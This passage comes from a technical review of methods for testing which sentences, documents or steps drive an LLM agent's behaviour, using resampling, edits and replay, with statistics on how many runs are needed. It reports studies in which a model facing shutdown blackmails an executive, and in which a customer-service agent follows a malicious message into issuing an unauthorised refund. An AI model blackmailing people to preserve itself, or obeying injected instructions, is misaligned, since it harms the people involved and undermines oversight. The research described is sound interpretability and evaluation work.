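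Resampling has its own weakness when a sentence is predictable. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) studied a method that replaces words with a language model's predictions. The method always gave highly predictable words a score close to zero, however much the classifier relied on them. Similarly, if an agent nearly always writes "I should check the order number first", most new continuations will contain the same idea. Bogdan and colleagues' filter removes these continuations but may leave few others.

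### Handwritten and resampled edits

A tester can also write a replacement sentence by hand. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with resampling in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. The researchers took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

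They then inserted sentences that might discourage the model, for instance by expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different run. For the resampled version, they had the model write many candidates at that exact point and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the experiment in a whistleblowing scenario. The table shows how the text immediately after the insertion changed:

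| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, but the difference in final behaviour was much larger. Resampled sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the other three kinds of insertion mostly had effects near zero.

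Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort the influence of reasoning. But the model receives only text, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it. The resampled sentences must therefore have worked better because of their content. They may have fitted the context better, or they may have included more than the researchers intended. For example, "Threatening Kyle would be wrong, so I'll write to the board instead" contains both an ethical concern and a decision. Testing handwritten sentences with equally specific content would help separate these explanations.

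Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detect edits to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy, so suspicion of tampering is probably not the main reason that handwritten edits fail.

A model may also repeat an idea after the tester removes it, so Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever the idea returned and counted the attempts needed to eliminate it. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. That second result partly follows from the measure, because a continuation that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end with a threat. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily commit blackmail without mentioning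 its own survival.

Scores for single sentences can also miss an influence that is spread over many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one piece of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint and, for each sentence, kept the reasoning up to that point and generated 100 continuations. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Deleting the hint late in a run would therefore leave much of its effect in place.

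### A tool that can search again

When part of the input is masked, a tool may find another source of evidence, a difficulty that rarely arises with Atari agents. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Learning to Seek Evidence* with an agent that examines chest X-rays. The agent can call a tool that scores the evidence for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and may mark a region of the image.

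Masking the regions human experts had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133 on average, compared with 0.084 for random masks. Masking the region the tool had chosen lowered it by 0.000. Huang and colleagues explain that the tool moves to the next most suspicious area, which scores almost the same. However, random masks in that comparison also lowered the score by 0.000, so something else may have kept it fixed. In its main mode, the tool returns one score for the whole image and no region, so there would be nothing to mask.

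The researchers then tested the agent instead of the tool. In 77 cases where the agent had used evidence, they masked the region and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 or 0). Higher scores are worse, and the score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They take this as proof that the visual evidence was integral to the agent's decisions.

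The test doesn't support that conclusion. It includes no random masks for comparison, although they had mattered in the first experiment. The study also gives no margin of error for the 77 cases. The agent may have made worse predictions partly because its own view of the X-ray contained a patch. More seriously, the tested agent used a setting called Prior, which the study elsewhere describes as a "non-visual source" of evidence. The same agent did slightly worse with the visual tool than with no tool, scoring 0.499 against 0.491 (lower is better). Even its score of 0.441 on the intact images is poor, because always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

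A better test would change what the tool returns and leave the image alone. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) falsifies only the part of the output that bears on the answer, using web search, code execution and a second language model as the tools, then measures how often the agent's final answer contains the false information. The tester could find out whether the marked region matters to the tool by masking it and preventing the tool from choosing another region.

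*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) instead edits the patient record that the agent consults. The agent then sees the change through its own tool calls, just as a game-playing agent sees an edit to the game's state on the screen. If the edit is consistent throughout the record, the agent can't find the old value in another section.

### Replaying a run with one part changed

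Resampling applies to text that the agent wrote. Instructions and tool outputs come from outside, so the tester has to edit them and then rerun the agent. Stopping after the next decision takes the fewest resources, but it misses later consequences, as a recorded-state test does. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) stops there because full reruns take many resources and can diverge for unrelated reasons. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the documentation for the AgentLens tool, describes options ranging from generating a single new response to resuming a run midway with working tools.

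For 1,000 questions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document a search agent had read, one at a time, and reran everything after it. After excluding runs with only one turn, they had 23,322 comparisons. They scored each document by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They also measured how much the document alone helped a separate model answer the question. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, and 35.7% of the documents seemed to help the agent but not the separate model.

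This doesn't show that a third of the documents mattered. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer and the next search, and added 0.13 turns. The researchers didn't replay any runs with nothing deleted, so we don't know how often the scores would have changed anyway. They expect this random variation to average out over thousands of comparisons, which it does for an average effect but not for the share of documents with a positive score. It also pushes correlations towards zero. Deleting a clearly irrelevant document would be a useful control.

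Replay can also test the agent's own steps. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer-service agent that reads a malicious message, looks up an order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it makes this bad decision in 20% of runs. If a tester reruns a failed run from the lookup, the failure rate falls from 100% to 20%. The lookup was harmless, but rerunning from there makes the agent decide again. Rerunning from the decision also lowers the rate to 20%, while rerunning from the refund call leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore blames the last step from which a rerun changes the failure rate, which here is the decision.

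Another solution is to compare neighbouring points in the run, as *Thought Anchors* does. The failure rate is 20% after the lookup and 100% after the decision, so the decision accounts for the whole 80-point rise. This rise is the decision's advantage with the sign reversed, because it measures failure instead of return.

Neither approach divides responsibility well when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested an artificial example in which the outcome is bad only if both steps go wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time. The methods then give:

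| Method | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the step | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Compare neighbouring points | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Shah's program estimated the Shapley values as 0.44 and 0.45. But to compute them, it has to keep some later steps while redrawing earlier ones. In a real transcript, this could leave a refund for an order that the agent never looked up. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes. It also doesn't cover tools with lasting side effects, such as sending an email, which a tester can't undo even by restoring the transcript exactly.

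*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for replacement steps that turn a failed run into a success. Here, too, the tester needs to rerun the original step, because if the agent succeeds 30% of the time from that point, about 30% of the reruns will succeed without any repair.

Edits to documents can have large effects but be hard to interpret. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that it supplied surveillance technology. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced this to 35%, and removing several possible motives together reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first but seemed to matter once the researchers removed stronger influences. They warn that it is often unclear what such an edit changes. For example, removing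 ethical content could also make the legal risk look smaller.

Researchers can also use prompt edits to check explanations based on a network's internal activity. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The team notes that the tools often identified both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but their output almost never included the claim that one caused the other.

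### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of a language-model agent can differ even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, 60,000 runs in total. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes through the tasks. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain.

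The variation is much larger for individual tasks, and this is the variation that matters when a tester replays one run. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. On the other 37.4% of tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the result could easily change by chance when a tester deletes a passage and replays the run once.

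The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only the second solved the task. This makes state shift harder to isolate than in a game with a fixed random seed, because an unedited rerun may also reach different states.

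If $N$ runs with the passage and $N$ without it each succeed with a probability near $p$, the difference has to exceed roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}}$$

to be significant at the 5% level. For $p=0.5$, that is 14 percentage points with 100 runs per version and 25 points with 30. Karvonen and colleagues use 30 responses per prompt and test 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour, so one investigation takes 150 to 450 responses in addition to the original 30. This is enough to find strong influences but not weak ones. A difference of 5 points would need about 770 runs per version. Testing every step of a 50-step run with 100 reruns each would take 5,000 reruns, many of them nearly as long as the original.

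A tester who wants to know what usually matters can use less compute by spreading the runs over many transcripts. To study how a model judges job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled each sentence only once, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This can show that calling a candidate overqualified usually hurts their chances, but not whether it decided a particular case.

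If a language model judges the outcomes, its errors add further noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated full runs of two agents three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points in their success rates. Judging the same runs three times gave similar standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. Scoring outcomes by a fixed rule, such as whether the agent issued a refund, avoids the noise from the judge.

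Testers can also reduce noise by using the same random numbers in both runs, as they can in a game. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this by recording the random number $g_w$ that the program adds to the score of each possible next token $w$. The agent chooses

$$w^* = \arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(w \mid H) + g_w\big],$$

and the replay uses the edited transcript with the same $g_w$. A small change in the probabilities then often leaves the choice unchanged. The method requires control over how the model samples its words, which commercial services may not offer. As in a game, it also helps less once the two runs diverge.
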